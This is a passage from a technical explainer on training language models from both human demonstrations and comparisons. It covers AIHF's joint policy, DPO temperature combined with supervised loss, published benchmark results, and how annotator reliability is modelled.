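$$\pi(A) = \frac{\text{demonstrations of A} + \text{comparisons won by A}}{\text{all demonstrations} + \text{all comparisons}}$$

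Suppose that A and B are equally good. Half of 100 demonstrations show A, and A wins 6 of 10 comparisons. The joint policy gives A a probability of 56/110, or 51%. In the usual sequence, supervised fine-tuning gives A 50%, and then reinforcement learning adds the log-odds from the comparisons, which raises it to 60%. The results are the same if A appears in 6 of 10 demonstrations and wins 50 of 100 comparisons. In both cases, the usual sequence gives the small, noisy dataset as much influence as the large one.

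With more than two responses, a comparison between responses $i$ and $j$ has an effective count of $1/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, the average number of responses one must draw from the policy to get either $i$ or $j$. If the two have a combined probability of 10%, one comparison counts as ten demonstrations, because only one demonstration in ten would show either response. Li and colleagues describe the joint policy as an average of the two separate policies, weighted by these counts. This is exact for two responses but generally approximate for more, because the joint policy and the comparison-only policy give different effective counts.

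The example treats the frequencies of people's choices as the target. If A appeared in 73% of demonstrations and won 73% of comparisons, the joint policy would choose A 73% of the time, while the usual sequence would choose it 88% of the time. The usual sequence would predict people's choices less accurately, but it would produce a better policy if A is the better response. The averaging also assumes that people are equally reliable when they give demonstrations and when they make comparisons.

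In experiments with a language model of about one billion parameters, a separate reward model scored AIHF higher than the usual sequence. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, AIHF scored 1.17 and the usual sequence scored 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90, so AIHF's advantage was larger with fewer comparisons.

The demonstrations in these experiments were responses that people had preferred to one alternative in a comparison dataset, but the demonstration model treats each as a choice from all possible responses. It therefore overstates how much each demonstration reveals. A lower $\beta_D$ might reduce this error, but Li and colleagues did not estimate one.

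### Temperature and supervised loss in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the KL-penalised policy expresses the reward gap in terms of the policy:

$$r(A)-r(B) = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

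DPO substitutes this expression for the reward into the comparison model with a coefficient of 1 and adjusts the policy to fit the data. If A wins 90% of comparisons with B, the reward gap is 2.20 at any temperature. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the policy's odds for A become $\exp(2.20/\tau)$, which is 9 to 1 at $\tau = 1$ and about 3.5 billion to 1 at $\tau = 0.1$. The temperature therefore determines how much more closely the trained model follows the reward than the people who made the comparisons did, not how reliable the comparisons are.

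This changes if the program adds a supervised loss on demonstrations, with a weight of $w_1$. The policy now also serves as a model of the demonstrators, so $\tau$ sets the relative coefficient to $1/\tau$, as in AIHF. Suppose 60% of demonstrations show A, A wins 90% of comparisons, and the program averages the loss over each source. The fitted policy then chooses A with these probabilities:

| Weight on supervised loss | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
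|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 93% |
| 1 | 75% | 64% |

Lowering the temperature makes A more likely when the supervised loss has a small weight, but less likely when the weight is 1. Because $\tau$ multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, the comparisons pull more weakly on the policy at a low temperature, but they keep pulling until the policy is much more extreme. The best $w_1$ at one temperature is therefore a poor guide to the best value at another. The table also shows the effect of the missing factor in the AIHF algorithm. With $w_1 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the AIHF objective would give A a probability of 64%, but the published gradient gives 93%, the same as an effective weight of 0.1.

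Li and colleagues tested three weights for this combination of DPO and supervised loss, which they call Direct AIHF. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. The table shows their scores on two of the six benchmarks and the average over all six, and the last row gives their result for ordinary DPO.

| $w_1$ | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | Average of six benchmarks |
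|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.6% | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| 0.001 | 58.7% | 36.8% | 63.8% |
| 0.0001 | 60.0% | 39.8% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 39.2% | 63.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement over existing methods is robust to the choice of weight. All three averages are above DPO's, but the differences are small and the table gives no margins of error. The average rises as the weight falls, yet a weight of zero should reproduce DPO, which has the lowest average. Either the best weight is very small but not zero, or other differences between the training runs explain part of the gap.

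The best weight is also far below the one implied by the data counts. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are averages, the joint likelihood gives $w_1 = 208{,}000/61{,}100 = 3.4$, which is 340 times the largest weight tested. This does not mean the demonstrations were unreliable, because a long demonstration contributes hundreds of token losses, the temperature already affects the balance, and the benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics rather than how well the model explains people's choices.

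Another reason to add a supervised loss is that DPO depends only on the relative probabilities of the compared responses, so it can leave the probability of other responses undetermined. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero, and people always prefer the first to the second. DPO can reach its minimum loss while putting most of the probability on the third response, which nobody has judged. A supervised loss on demonstrations of the first response would discourage this. A weight chosen to guard against such gaps in the data need not reflect how reliable the demonstrators are.

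### Tuned weights and estimates of reliability

Recent methods often contain both tuned weights and some measure of noise. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that learns to score edited images from comparisons and from written explanations of the scores, with a fixed weight of 0.7 on the language loss. GPT-5 wrote the explanations, so the weight could not measure a human demonstrator's reliability.

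The comparison loss in the same method does allow for inconsistent human labels. The model predicts a normal distribution for each image's score instead of a single number. If we average the Boltzmann probability over these distributions, a wider spread moves the prediction towards 50%, much as a lower coefficient would. For average scores that differ by 2, the predicted chance that the higher-scoring image wins is 88% with no spread, about 82% if each score has a standard deviation of 1, and about 67% if the standard deviation is 3. However, the model predicts one spread per image, whoever labels it, so the spread cannot distinguish a careless annotator from an image on which careful people disagree.

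Among the other methods from 2025 and 2026, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* comes closest to estimating human reliability, because it gives each annotator a signed coefficient. Engineers choose the loss weight in AIHF and the temperature in DPO based on how these settings affect performance.

AIHF could instead learn its relative coefficient along with the reward, if the two sources overlapped and training continued long enough to fit both. A better estimate of the coefficient would not necessarily produce a better language model, because AIHF uses the same policy to model the demonstrators and to answer users. If demonstrators write the better of two responses only 60% of the time, a policy that models them accurately also does so only 60% of the time. A designer can avoid this by using one temperature to learn the reward from demonstrations and a lower one to train the final policy.
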